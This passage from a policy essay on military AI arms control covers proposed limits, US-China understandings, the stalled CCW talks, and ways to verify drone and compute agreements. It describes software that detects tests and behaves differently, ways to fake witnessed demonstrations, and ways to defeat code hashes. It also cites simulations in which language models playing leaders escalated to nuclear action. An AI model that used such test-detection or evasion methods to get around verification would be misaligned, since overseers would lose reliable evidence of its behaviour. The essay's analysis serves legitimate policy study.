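This rule would forbid states to let AI decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. It would not require counting weapons. Most powers would lose very little by accepting it, since few leaders want to hand over that decision, and they would gain some protection against a war started by a software error. A state would lose more if it feared that a surprise attack could kill its leaders before they ordered a reply. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter for that reason.

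Some experiments suggest the risk is real. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A 2025 study of 12 newer models had similar results, and better reasoning did not eliminate the problem. Both sets of models are now out of date, and a role-playing exercise is very different from a real command system, so the studies are a reason for caution but can't be used to estimate the danger.

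The rule is clear, but it applies only late in the process. AI could still produce the warning of an attack and recommend a response, leaving a president a few minutes to agree. Fujimoto and Benz write that the Pentagon's plan to connect its sensors and commanders relies on AI to interpret incoming data, and that the plan includes nuclear command and control. Lamberth and Scharre add that a rival probably couldn't observe what AI does inside such a system. Each side would therefore have to trust that the other had its own reasons to comply.

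#### Autonomous weapons aimed at people

A ban could cover weapons that select and attack people without further human action, while allowing those that attack ships, radars or incoming missiles. Its supporters can point to the 1997 landmine ban, which also covers weapons that victims set off themselves, without anyone choosing them as targets.

Major powers would lose little at sea and in the air by limiting AI weapons that target people, because the most important targets there are machines. Armies that fight infantry at close range would lose more, especially where jamming cuts the link between pilot and drone, as it does in Ukraine. A state with fewer soldiers than its enemy would also lose a way to make up the difference.

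An army could get around the ban by aiming at vehicles, since a drone that attacks a lorry also kills the soldiers inside. Evidence of a violation would be hard to find, because software that recognises people also has uses in search and rescue, and the wreckage of a drone may not reveal whether anyone approved the attack.

#### The size of swarms

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with each other, so one operator can direct many at once. A treaty might limit swarms to, say, 50 drones. The major powers would gain some protection against attacks that overwhelm their defences, and might avoid an expensive race to build larger swarms.

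Swarms are hard to count. Two hundred drones in the air could be one swarm of 200 or four swarms of 50, depending on which drones exchange messages, and a software update could merge the four. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states worried about swarms of small anti-personnel drones could ban all armed small drones, whatever software they run. Cold War negotiators similarly limited whole classes of missiles because they could not easily tell which ones carried nuclear warheads. A ban on all armed small drones would be much easier to verify, but armies would be less willing to accept it because it would also take away the piloted drones that both armies in Ukraine depend on.

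A cap on the total number of small drones would be a compromise. But these drones are cheap and quick to build, so a state could respect the cap in peacetime and exceed it soon after a war began. This would favour the country with the largest civilian drone industry, currently China, so the United States has a good reason to refuse.

#### Autonomy in crisis zones

States could keep armed autonomous craft out of a dangerous area such as the Taiwan Strait, or agree on how such craft must behave there. Lamberth and Scharre propose agreeing on behaviour, through an "international autonomous incidents agreement" for uncrewed vessels. They model it on the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for warships that met at sea. A new agreement could specify how an autonomous vessel must behave near other ships and how an armed one must signal before using force. Other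 navies could see whether a vessel complied without reading its code, although a software update could change its behaviour overnight.

Neither power would give up a weapon under these rules, and neither wants a collision between two uncrewed boats to start a war. The United States would lose more than China from an exclusion zone. China's bases are next to the strait, while most American forces would have to cross an ocean, and uncrewed craft are one way to make up for that distance. Of the four candidates, rules of behaviour seem to me the best fit with Scharre and Lamberth's criteria, because both powers would give up little and violations would be visible.

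### What the United States and China have agreed

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each until it expired in February 2026. China was never a party to it. Before a US–Chinese summit in May 2026, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) reported that Beijing had already refused to discuss the size of its nuclear arsenal. New START's expiry matters for AI weapons because Scharre and Lamberth found that states often build new limits on older ones that worked.

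In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, rather than AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) describes this as the result of a year of "grinding diplomacy". The agreement required no change in US policy, since the Biden administration had already adopted human control in 2022. It does not provide for inspections, and Russia is not a party to it.

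The United States and China kept talking under Donald Trump. After the May 2026 summit in Beijing, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that they had agreed to continue discussing guardrails on AI, but that the United States also wanted to "maintain an advantage" (Mitchell, 2026, *Hegseth*). In July, MacCarthy and Schonander advised both sides to exchange technical practices rather than attempt an arms control deal (2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). They wanted export controls left out of the talks, and warned that a 2024 meeting in Geneva had stalled. In September, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*).

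Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen in November 2026, by the American account. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that both leaders wanted humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He also said that superintelligence, the administration's term for advanced AI, should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*).

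This goes beyond nuclear weapons, but "major" is vague. A drone that picks out a single lorry would presumably not count as major. A week later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

### What they have refused

The major powers have been less willing to accept rules negotiated among many countries. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* describes declining support for the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). China endorsed the first declaration, in The Hague in 2023. More than 60 countries, including the United States but not China, signed the second in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States, China, Russia and Israel were not among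 them.

The 2026 declaration drew on a report by an international commission of experts, who wanted humans to be responsible for military AI from design to use and AI never to authorise a nuclear strike. Washington and Beijing had already accepted the nuclear point, so they presumably objected to something else. Hiebert points to a January 2026 memo in which Hegseth called for removing "bureaucratic barriers" to military AI and foresaw using AI agents in "kill chain execution". The 2026 NPT review conference failed to address the links between AI and nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026).

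#### The vote in New York

States have tried to agree on binding rules mainly through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

On 29 October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, as Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, but China did not.

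The resolution could not force the CCW to act, and "an instrument" need not be legally binding. Fewer states supported a binding text. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 that backed one or were open to negotiating one, according to the legal news service Jurist. That count is not directly comparable with the vote on the resolution, because fewer states belong to the CCW than to the United Nations.

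#### The conference in Geneva

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador chosen to chair the relevant committee, had suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028.

Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the text grew weaker. Russia held up the agenda on Monday. A clear majority backed a binding protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening other states had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, delegates saw a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By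 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

The final mandate gives a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an instrument. The parties will decide afterwards, again by consensus, whether it becomes a binding protocol. Løvold, whose newsletter is published by the group Lex International, considers the consensus requirement a veto for Washington and Moscow. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the mandate a "significant step forward". Both readings are compatible with the text, but Løvold's fits the night's bargaining better, since the majority gave up almost all the wording that would have committed the two powers.

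The positions behind the bargaining differed:

- The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions.
- Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, and that the talks must take account of states' defence interests.
- China has been ambiguous. Hiebert notes that it has sometimes supported a ban while its armed forces try to automate nearly every aspect of warfare. In a 2022 paper for the CCW, China described as unacceptable only weapons with an extreme set of features, including that nobody could stop them once they had started.
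- European states mostly wanted more. Austria, Belgium and Ireland co-sponsored the proposal for a protocol, and Norway called for "a strong negotiation mandate for prohibitions and regulations".

Bessent announced the Shenzhen understanding on the last scheduled day of the Geneva conference. Scharre and Lamberth's criteria help explain why the United States could accept the understanding but resist a CCW protocol. The understanding involves only two states and, as far as anyone has explained it, requires neither to give up a weapon. A CCW protocol might restrict weapons that the United States is already developing, and Russia could refuse to join.

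### The argument that AI cannot be capped

Some critics of AI arms control think the major powers are right to refuse. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that the United States should develop military AI as fast as possible and deny China the chips, software and expertise it needs. Their argument rests on three premises.

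#### AI is an enabling technology that nobody can count

Dodge and Hochberg call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and draft a phishing campaign at noon, without any change that an inspector could see. States compete over computing time, model weights, engineers and electricity, and Dodge and Hochberg think that none of these lends itself to inspections or ceilings. (They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the part of the article that contains this argument. That has no bearing on whether it is right.)

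Scharre and Lamberth agree that AI is more like electricity than like a submarine, but they argue that states managed to define and regulate particular industrial weapons without limiting industry. Some of those rules failed because of how the weapons worked in war, not because the weapons were hard to define. None of the four candidate limits would cap AI itself. AI's resemblance to electricity is a strong argument against a treaty on the capabilities of models, or a limit on swarms that depends on their software, but a weak one against rules on how an uncrewed boat approaches a warship.

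Dodge and Hochberg's remedy also depends on tracking AI hardware. They report that existing export controls are badly evaded, citing Singapore's 2025 charges against three men over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters finding that at least 11 Chinese entities had sought restricted chips through cloud services. If the United States can track chips well enough to keep them from China, a treaty could use some of the same information. They might answer that export controls slow a rival down even when some chips get through, whereas a treaty that can be evaded restrains only the side that complies. That answer depends on their next premise.

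#### Rivals will cheat

They argue that China wants AI arms control because it "intends to cheat". In their view, American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty at home, while the Communist Party would stop anyone from enforcing it in China. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record in the Cold War, and add that a cheater learns more from inspections than a state that complies does.

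Versailles is a poor precedent because the victors imposed it on Germany, and Dodge and Hochberg themselves say that other governments knew about the violations but lacked the will to respond. The Soviet record is more useful. Moscow ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining a treaty that had no inspectors, but it destroyed the missiles banned by the INF Treaty while American inspectors watched. After those inspections ended, Russia tested a missile that Washington said violated the treaty. This suggests that cheating depends heavily on the chance of detection.

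Scharre and Lamberth argue that states keep to their agreements because they fear retaliation, not because they respect law. A deal with a government that ignores its own courts can therefore last if the other side can detect a violation and reply in kind. But they also report that democratic institutions can make a state more likely to keep complying after its opponent has stopped, which gives some support to Dodge and Hochberg. Their premise remains a serious objection to limits on software, where violations are hardest to detect.

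#### Limits favour the laggard

Dodge and Hochberg argue that China is behind in large AI models and in the hardware to run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down. That would be true of a pause that let China catch up, but a cap could preserve its rivals' lead. For example, the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty allowed Japan only three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and the United States each.

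Which country is behind also depends on the weapon. Small drones need little computing power, and Hiebert judges that China is "way ahead" in some areas of military capability. If limits favour the country that is behind, a cap on small drones might suit the United States, provided that it could also deal with China's capacity to build more.

China's behaviour only partly fits the premise that it sees AI arms control mainly as a way to restrain the United States. A government with that aim might be expected to sign what was on offer, but China stayed out of the REAIM declarations of 2024 and 2026. Dodge and Hochberg would probably reply that Beijing wants to write the rules itself, and they cite its 2025 proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization.

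Fujimoto and Benz, who support arms control, accept part of this critique. They concede that it may be too early for binding limits, because governments are still working out how they want to use AI and private companies are developing it faster than diplomats can negotiate. In the meantime, they see a use for confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and contact without capping anything. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September is one such measure.

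## Checking what a major power's weapons software does

Suppose a major power promises that no drone in its fleet attacks people without an operator's order, and a rival wants to check. The promise could mean that the drones' software prevents them from attacking on their own, or that they have never done so. It also covers any drones the state keeps hidden. Each way of checking gives evidence on only some of these points.

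States often make arms control agreements without checks. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) analysed 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Some rules hold without checks. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) gives the examples of the rules against blinding lasers and dumdum bullets, which expand inside the body. But those weapons win few battles, whereas a drone that fires seconds before its enemy might win many, so a rival would want evidence of compliance.

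### Satellites, spies and behaviour in battle

The United States and the Soviet Union checked their first missile limits, the SALT I agreements of 1972, using only satellites and other remote sensors, because the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would spy. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews half a century of checks on nuclear arms agreements. States readily accepted satellite monitoring, and some later treaties made it easier by banning nets over mobile missiles or requiring states to open the roofs above them.

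Satellites expose little that a rival can't already see. They could count a drone fleet's larger aircraft, control stations and aerials, and a base with thousands of drones but only a handful of control stations would raise questions about whether people control each drone. But small drones fit into any warehouse, and photographs can't show whether a drone needs a human order to attack.

Spies and whistleblowers may know what a major power's weapons software does. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, suggests intercepting orders and looking at doctrine and training, since an army has to prepare its soldiers to use an autonomous weapon. These methods can miss a software setting, because only a few people need to know about it. Other governments may also doubt the evidence. Baker notes that documents from a national intelligence agency might be fakes, and an agency that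 proves they are genuine may expose its source.

Drones' behaviour in battle may also reveal that they are operating autonomously. Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare at King's College London, would look for reactions faster than any person's, and for hundreds of drones that adapt together to events. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, adds another sign, an attack that splits into more independent groups than the attacker could plausibly have operators for. These signs are suggestive at best. Drones on pre-programmed routes can arrive in large numbers without choosing any targets, and a state could build a short delay into its software to imitate a human operator, though the delay would sacrifice some of the speed that made autonomy attractive.

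### What the hardware gives away

A drone with neither a cockpit nor a data link to an operator must be meant to work alone. Gubrud (2014) accepts this in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, but warns that a drone with a data link may still be able to attack without using it.

Processors are a weaker clue. Kallenborn thinks that a drone without a specialised AI chip is very unlikely to be autonomous. In *AI Verification*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Mittelsteadt (2021) expects large, fast systems to need AI chips. But he points out that an ordinary processor can also run AI software, though more slowly, and may be enough for a small drone. The chip test is therefore least reliable for the small, cheap drones that armies field in the largest numbers. Finding a chip also proves little, because a piloted drone may use one to steer the last stretch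 to a target its operator chose.

Checking a weapon for chips exposes less than reading its software does. Investigators can get the same clues from wreckage without anyone's permission, and can sometimes recover flight logs and video, unless the drone's memory is encrypted or the drone has destroyed itself.

Inspectors could easily verify a ban on all armed drones by looking for bomb bays, guns and attachment points under the wings. Altmann would prefer such a ban on security grounds too, but about 40 countries already own armed drones, and he concedes that it is too late for one.

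#### The neutron test for Soviet missiles

The 1987 INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but permitted the longer-range SS-25. Both travelled in closed canisters, and the Americans worried that an SS-25 canister might hide an SS-20, so negotiators had to find a way to tell them apart. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so they gave off different patterns of fast neutrons, which pass through the canister wall.

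The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes the procedure. In the summer of 1989 an American team took benchmark readings at one base of each type, and its Soviet escorts confirmed them. At later inspections the team measured the outside of each canister. A reading within 50% of the benchmark meant the missile was permitted. If the difference was larger, the Soviets had to open the canister. The inspectors could also have one randomly chosen canister opened, whatever the readings. Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, designed the detectors. Inspectors later used them under START and New START, according to Sandia Lab News.

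The test worked because the number of warheads was a physical fact that the Soviets could not easily disguise, and because the reading revealed little else about them. Fujimoto and Benz write that there is no comparable measurement for AI. A drone that waits for an order to fire may have the same weight, shape and wiring as one that doesn't, and the difference may not show until one fires without an order.

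Mittelsteadt suggests a check a little closer to the neutron test, using the faint radio emissions that computers give off as they run. A monitor attached to an inspected drone could record these emissions and raise an alarm if the pattern changed. The alarm would show that something was different, but not whether the new software broke the rule. He leaves open whether this is technically feasible.

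### Witnessed tests

A state could invite its rival to watch its drones fly over dummy soldiers and hold their fire until an operator gives the order. The observers would learn that those drones, with those settings, held their fire that day. They might also learn how well the sensors work and at what range, so the host would choose easy conditions to try to reveal less.

Such a demonstration is easy to fake. Gubrud and Altmann warn that turning a supervised weapon into a fully autonomous one could be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch", and the host would leave the switch off during the demonstration. Software can also be written to detect a test and behave differently during it. In 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and made the cars run more cleanly during them.

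A rival learns more from weapons tests that a state would rather hide. During the Cold War each superpower tracked the other's missile tests by radar, and some treaties required them to exchange flight data. Gubrud and Altmann expect that powerful autonomous weapons would also need a lot of testing under full autonomous control, and that a state could hardly hide such tests on a large scale. That seems right for an uncrewed warship or bomber but is less convincing for a small drone, because developers can do much of the testing in simulation and the rest on an ordinary firing range.

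### Reading the code and the weights

Inspectors who want to know what a drone can do will eventually ask to see its software. The usual objection is that they would need to see all of it, since a hidden program anywhere on board might control the weapon. Armed forces would refuse, and the complete software may be too long and obscure for inspectors to understand anyway.

Mittelsteadt proposes inspecting only the part of a drone's software that fires its weapons. He divides the software into "verification zones", which inspectors may read, and "quarantine zones", which stay secret and which inspectors must assume contain AI. The system that releases weapons is a verification zone, and fuel management, for example, is a quarantine zone. A short program between the zones, called a checkpoint, controls which instructions get through. It might let a secret navigation program pass on a target's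 coordinates but block any command to fire that doesn't come from the operator. Inspectors then trace where the firing command can come from, and the drone fails the inspection if it can come from a quarantine zone.

This design would expose a few pages of code instead of the whole program. Mittelsteadt admits that existing drones aren't built this way, that the checkpoint might slow them down, and that knowing how it works makes it easier to attack. Tracing a command back to the radio receiver also doesn't show that a person sent it, because a program at the control station could have done so. The verification zone would therefore have to extend to the station.

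A drone's model weights are harder to judge than its checkpoint, because reading them does not reveal what the model will do. Researchers are trying to translate such models into concepts people can understand, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods cannot yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive. A rule about who gives the order depends mainly on the checkpoint, so this limitation matters less there. A rule that drones may attack vehicles but never people would depend on the model itself, and inspectors could only test it on a sample of images that might not be representative.

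Cryptography might let a state prove something about its code without showing it. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) applies this to secret systems that must meet a public specification. For a drone, the specification might be that the weapon never fires without a prior order. The paper warns that a badly chosen specification can itself reveal secrets about the system, and that nobody has found a systematic way to avoid this. The proof also covers only the system the owner submitted, so inspectors would still need to establish that the drones were running it.

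### Sampling a fleet

Inspectors cannot take apart 10,000 drones, but they can pick some at random. If a share p of the fleet breaks the rule, the chance that a sample of n drones includes at least one violator is about

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 drones, or 1%, break the rule. An inspector who checks 100 drones at random has about a 63% chance of finding at least one of them, and an inspector who checks 300 has about a 95% chance. The IAEA uses the same reasoning when it measures containers of nuclear material. Baker reports that it aims for a 90–95% chance of detection for the most sensitive kinds of material.

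The chance of finding a violation depends on how many drones break the rule and how reliably each check detects it. If only ten drones break the rule, inspectors who check 300 have about a 26% chance of finding at least one, and they would have to check roughly 2,600 for a 95% chance. If 100 drones break the rule but each check recognises a violation only half the time, checking 300 gives about a 78% chance.

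The sample also has to come from the whole fleet, but inspectors see only what the state has declared. This was the most damaging gap in nuclear inspections. According to Baker, no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under the IAEA's standard safeguards, but Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret facilities, which those safeguards were not designed to detect and did not detect. Some of Iraq's stood next to buildings that inspectors were visiting. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the Iraqi programme, many states accepted a stronger agreement that lets the IAEA inspect almost any location. A drone treaty that covered only declared bases would have the same gap, and a workshop full of drones is much easier to hide than an enrichment plant.

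#### The next software update

Sampling works for nuclear material because a container that is full on Monday is unlikely to be empty on Tuesday without someone opening it. But a state can change the software on all its drones overnight. Suppose inspectors check 300 drones on Monday and find every one compliant. On Tuesday the state sends all 10,000 drones in its fleet a new version that attacks without an order. Even checking the entire fleet on Monday would not have ruled this out. For this reason, Altmann considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that a drone cannot attack autonomously.

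Hardware that reveals tampering could keep an inspection's findings valid for longer. Mittelsteadt proposes that inspectors record a cryptographic hash of the approved code. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, 64 characters long for one common function, and nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the file. Changing a single letter of the file gives a completely different string. At the next visit inspectors hash the code again, and if the strings differ, someone has changed it. A small device on the drone could also hash the code regularly and transmit the result.

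A state could cheat by keeping an untouched copy of the approved code for the device to read while the drone runs something else. To prevent this, the drone's hardware would need secure boot, which starts only software with an approved hash, and a casing that shows if anyone has opened it. Both sides would then have to trust the chip. A state would be unlikely to let its rival make chips for its drones, and the rival would suspect a back door in any chip the state made itself.

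Armies at war also have good reasons to change their software, for instance when the enemy adopts new camouflage. Mittelsteadt's hash can cover just a verification zone, so the checkpoint could stay fixed while engineers retrain the rest of the software. This looks like the most practical version. But a state that wanted autonomous drones in a crisis could break the seals. Inspectors would notice at their next visit, or when the transmissions stopped, and by then the drones might already be in use. At the front, the transmissions would probably stop anyway, because broadcasting gives away a drone's position.

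### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann, both physicists, conclude that inspectors should stop trying to prove what a weapon cannot do and check what it did. A later update cannot alter an attack that has already happened. They wrote their proposal for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who campaign for limits on military robots. It works as follows:

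1. When an operator selects a target and orders an attack, the control station saves a record of the moments up to and including the order. The record contains the video that the operator saw, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A device at the station stores a hash of this record and the exact time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call it a "glass box", because everyone may know how it works.
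3. When the weapon fires, a second glass box on board stores the time and a hash of the weapon's own data.
4. Immediately afterwards, the station sends its hash and time over the data link to the box on the weapon.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically, check that the boxes work and copy the hashes and times. The records themselves stay with the state.
6. If there is good reason to suspect that an attack was autonomous, the organisation asks the state for the record and hashes it again. If the result matches the stored hash, nobody has altered the record since the attack.

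The order must have an earlier time than the shot to have caused it. The station's hash in the weapon's box shows that the station and the weapon were in contact.

Altmann's 2024 version adds random checks to the ones prompted by suspicion. The organisation would wait to check a record until it no longer mattered to the fighting, usually for some months and not much longer than a year. The sampling arithmetic used for drones also works for attacks. If 1% of 10,000 recorded attacks lacked a proper order, checking 300 randomly chosen records would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one such attack, provided the violation was visible in the record.

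The scheme exposes much less than a code inspection would. Altmann rightly argues that the stored hashes would be useless to an enemy who stole them, but the times stored with them would show how many attacks each control station had ordered and when, which an enemy might well find useful. He also expects few technical obstacles and negligible costs, since armed forces already record their remote attacks.

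#### How the records could mislead

A matching hash proves that a record is unaltered, but the record may have been false from the start. For example, a video could show a soldier with both hands on the controls while software chose the target and fired. Gubrud and Altmann would require the operator to confirm each target with an unmistakable action, and would not let a commander rely on the machine's assessment of the target. A camera can record the action, but it cannot show whether anyone judged the target independently of the machine.

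On 28 February 2026, a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed 168 people, according to Iranian authorities. Wan and colleagues, citing an investigation by Military Times, attribute the strike to a targeting failure: the Pentagon's Maven system had processed old data that still listed the school as a military compound. A person presumably ordered the launch of the Tomahawk missile. If so, a sealed record would have confirmed the order, and the attack would have passed a test that checks only whether a person gave one.

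A state could also hide an attack by keeping its record out of the organisation's files. Random checks draw on the hashes in those files, so they would never reach that attack. Someone would have to notice it and show whose weapon it was. Every remotely operated weapon would have to be registered, so inspectors could ask what happened to drones that had disappeared from the register, but drones disappear constantly at the front.

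One-way attack drones destroy the box along with themselves. Altmann proposes that the drone send its data to the control station just before it strikes, so that the station can store both hashes. Jamming would often prevent this, and is one reason armies want drones that can finish an attack alone. The station would then have the operator's order but no evidence that the drone hit the chosen target. Altmann lists self-destructing weapons, automatic defences against incoming missiles and the whole subject of cheating among the matters that need more work.

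A state might also refuse to hand over a record. A drone treaty could count a missing record as a breach, which would at least give states a reason to keep their records in order. Baker explains that the IAEA can similarly report a state to the UN Security Council merely because it cannot confirm compliance, although in practice it tends to wait for fairly clear evidence of a serious violation.

Given these gaps, sealed records would deter routine violations in a long war more than they would deter a surprise attack, because the evidence arrives months later. They can still be used to answer more of the original question than the other methods can, because they concern the operator's order itself.

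### Monitoring large computing clusters

Most recent research on verifying AI agreements is about data centres, not weapons. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify, because developers cannot build the most advanced models without it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed plan, which applies to the use of thousands of AI chips for several months at a time.

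They divide the problem much as nuclear inspectors do. A state declares what its clusters are doing, and inspectors check that the declarations are true and that there are no secret clusters. Three technical methods would help:

- Security features inside the chips could log what the chips do.
- Taps on the network could record the data that passes between them.
- Sensors could measure electricity use, to show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing.

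Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence would add evidence that does not depend on the equipment. Baker and colleagues designed each of the six methods to work alone, so that a state would have to defeat all of them. They expect states could probably get around the technical methods, because engineers have yet to build or stress-test much of the equipment.

Work in 2026 has begun to develop parts of this plan. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a gateway device that would capture a cluster's traffic for later checks that both sides could trust, but it does not address whether the declared work complies with an agreement. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), published in November, checks declared workloads using measurements of the electric current that an Nvidia H200 chip draws.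 This is the closest AI equivalent to the INF neutron detector, since it measures a physical quantity from outside the software. However, the neutron detector was used to distinguish between two known missiles, and a chip's owner can write new programs that imitate permitted ones.

Inspectors could do some of this work in person. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspections of data centres can often replace technical methods that are not ready yet. But inspections require the host to reveal more, which the technical methods were meant to avoid.

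Even perfect monitoring of large computing clusters would prove very little about whether a state was keeping the promise about drones. A vision model that recognises people needs far less computing than these plans cover, so a state could train it on a few machines in an ordinary office. Monitoring would be more relevant to the large models that armed forces use for planning and command. It could show that a state had trained such a model, and perhaps which tests the model had passed, but not what an army later connected it to.

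The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes its members as "cautious optimists" about verification. It thinks some things are verifiable today, but industry alone is unlikely to reach the level of security that states demand in arms control. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* says that on 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. Amodo has a commercial interest in verification because it supplies hardware for verification research, including the equipment for the H200 measurements.

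### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues that better instruments can make agreements harder. His test case in *Proving the Negative*, published in August (Daley 2026), is an agreement in which the United States and China would declare and monitor every AI training run above a certain size.

He starts from the trade-off between transparency and security, then adds a feedback loop. AI makes it easier to detect a forbidden training run, but it also helps an analyst extract secrets from harmless-looking data. Records of when chips are busy or broken might reveal how fast a laboratory works, or how quickly a country could mobilise its computers. AI systems a few years from now may be able to extract more from data stored today. A state that fears this will share less data. Its rival then becomes less certain that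 the state is complying and asks for more access, which makes the state more fearful.

Domestic politics also drives the loop. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, points out that both figures were political judgements about how much doubt was tolerable and did not come from seismology. The treaty agreed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that required inspections. Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify it.

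Daley's remedy is a requirement he calls "filterability". Monitoring equipment should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the equipment collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore anything else they see would not be enough. He also wants experts from both sides to test the equipment before governments fix their negotiating positions. For the most sensitive tests, the experts would publish their conclusions and the uncertainty in them, but keep the methods secret to avoid showing states how to cheat. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges the same danger in its own proposals.

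Daley says it is "conjecture" whether filterability would work against a determined state. He concedes that researchers have measured and reduced leakage in only six narrow verification tasks, far less than a whole treaty would require, and that no safeguard can restrict what intelligence agencies infer from other sources. He also concedes that his measures would slow the loop but not break it, and would help only if both states wanted an agreement. A country that expected a lasting advantage from winning the AI race would have little reason to give its rival any warning. Daley also accepts that the size of training runs is a temporary measure, because models can gain abilities without a new training run.

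Daley's argument shows that better monitoring can make agreement harder, not that it usually does. In Coe and Vaynman's model, better analysis raises both the chance of detecting a violation and what the monitoring state would gain in a conflict, and the outcome depends on which rises faster. Daley doesn't measure either. Satellites and neutron detectors made agreement easier because each revealed what the treaty was about and little more. His warning applies most strongly where treaty-relevant information is difficult to separate from other information, as in a data centre's activity logs or a drone's source code. Sealed attack records come closer to filterability, although they would still reveal the stored times.

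Baker's history is somewhat encouraging because it shows that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. IAEA safeguards covered only research reactors at first, then all declared facilities, and finally suspected secret ones. The superpowers opened their intermediate-range missile bases to inspectors before they did the same for long-range missiles. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited system that governments can easily strengthen, and developing methods that protect secrets before anyone needs them. His optimism is about industrial-scale AI training, where the chips are at least rare and specialised. Drone software is neither rare nor specialised, so it is mainly the advice to start small that applies to it.

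Altmann suggests that states could start before any treaty exists by voluntarily sealing their attack records and giving the hashes to an intermediary they trust, who could later confirm that a published recording was genuine. A state accused of an autonomous attack would then have a way to clear itself. The idea still needs a trial, and preparing for one can take a long time. Scientists spent two decades developing the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban, and Daley thinks there will not be that much time for AI.

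## Limiting what smaller states can buy or build

Governments that sell weapons can keep them from a smaller state without its consent, but only if enough other suppliers also refuse to sell. A state that builds its own weapons is harder to limit, because it may need only parts and software from abroad.

### From a shared list to a check on the buyer

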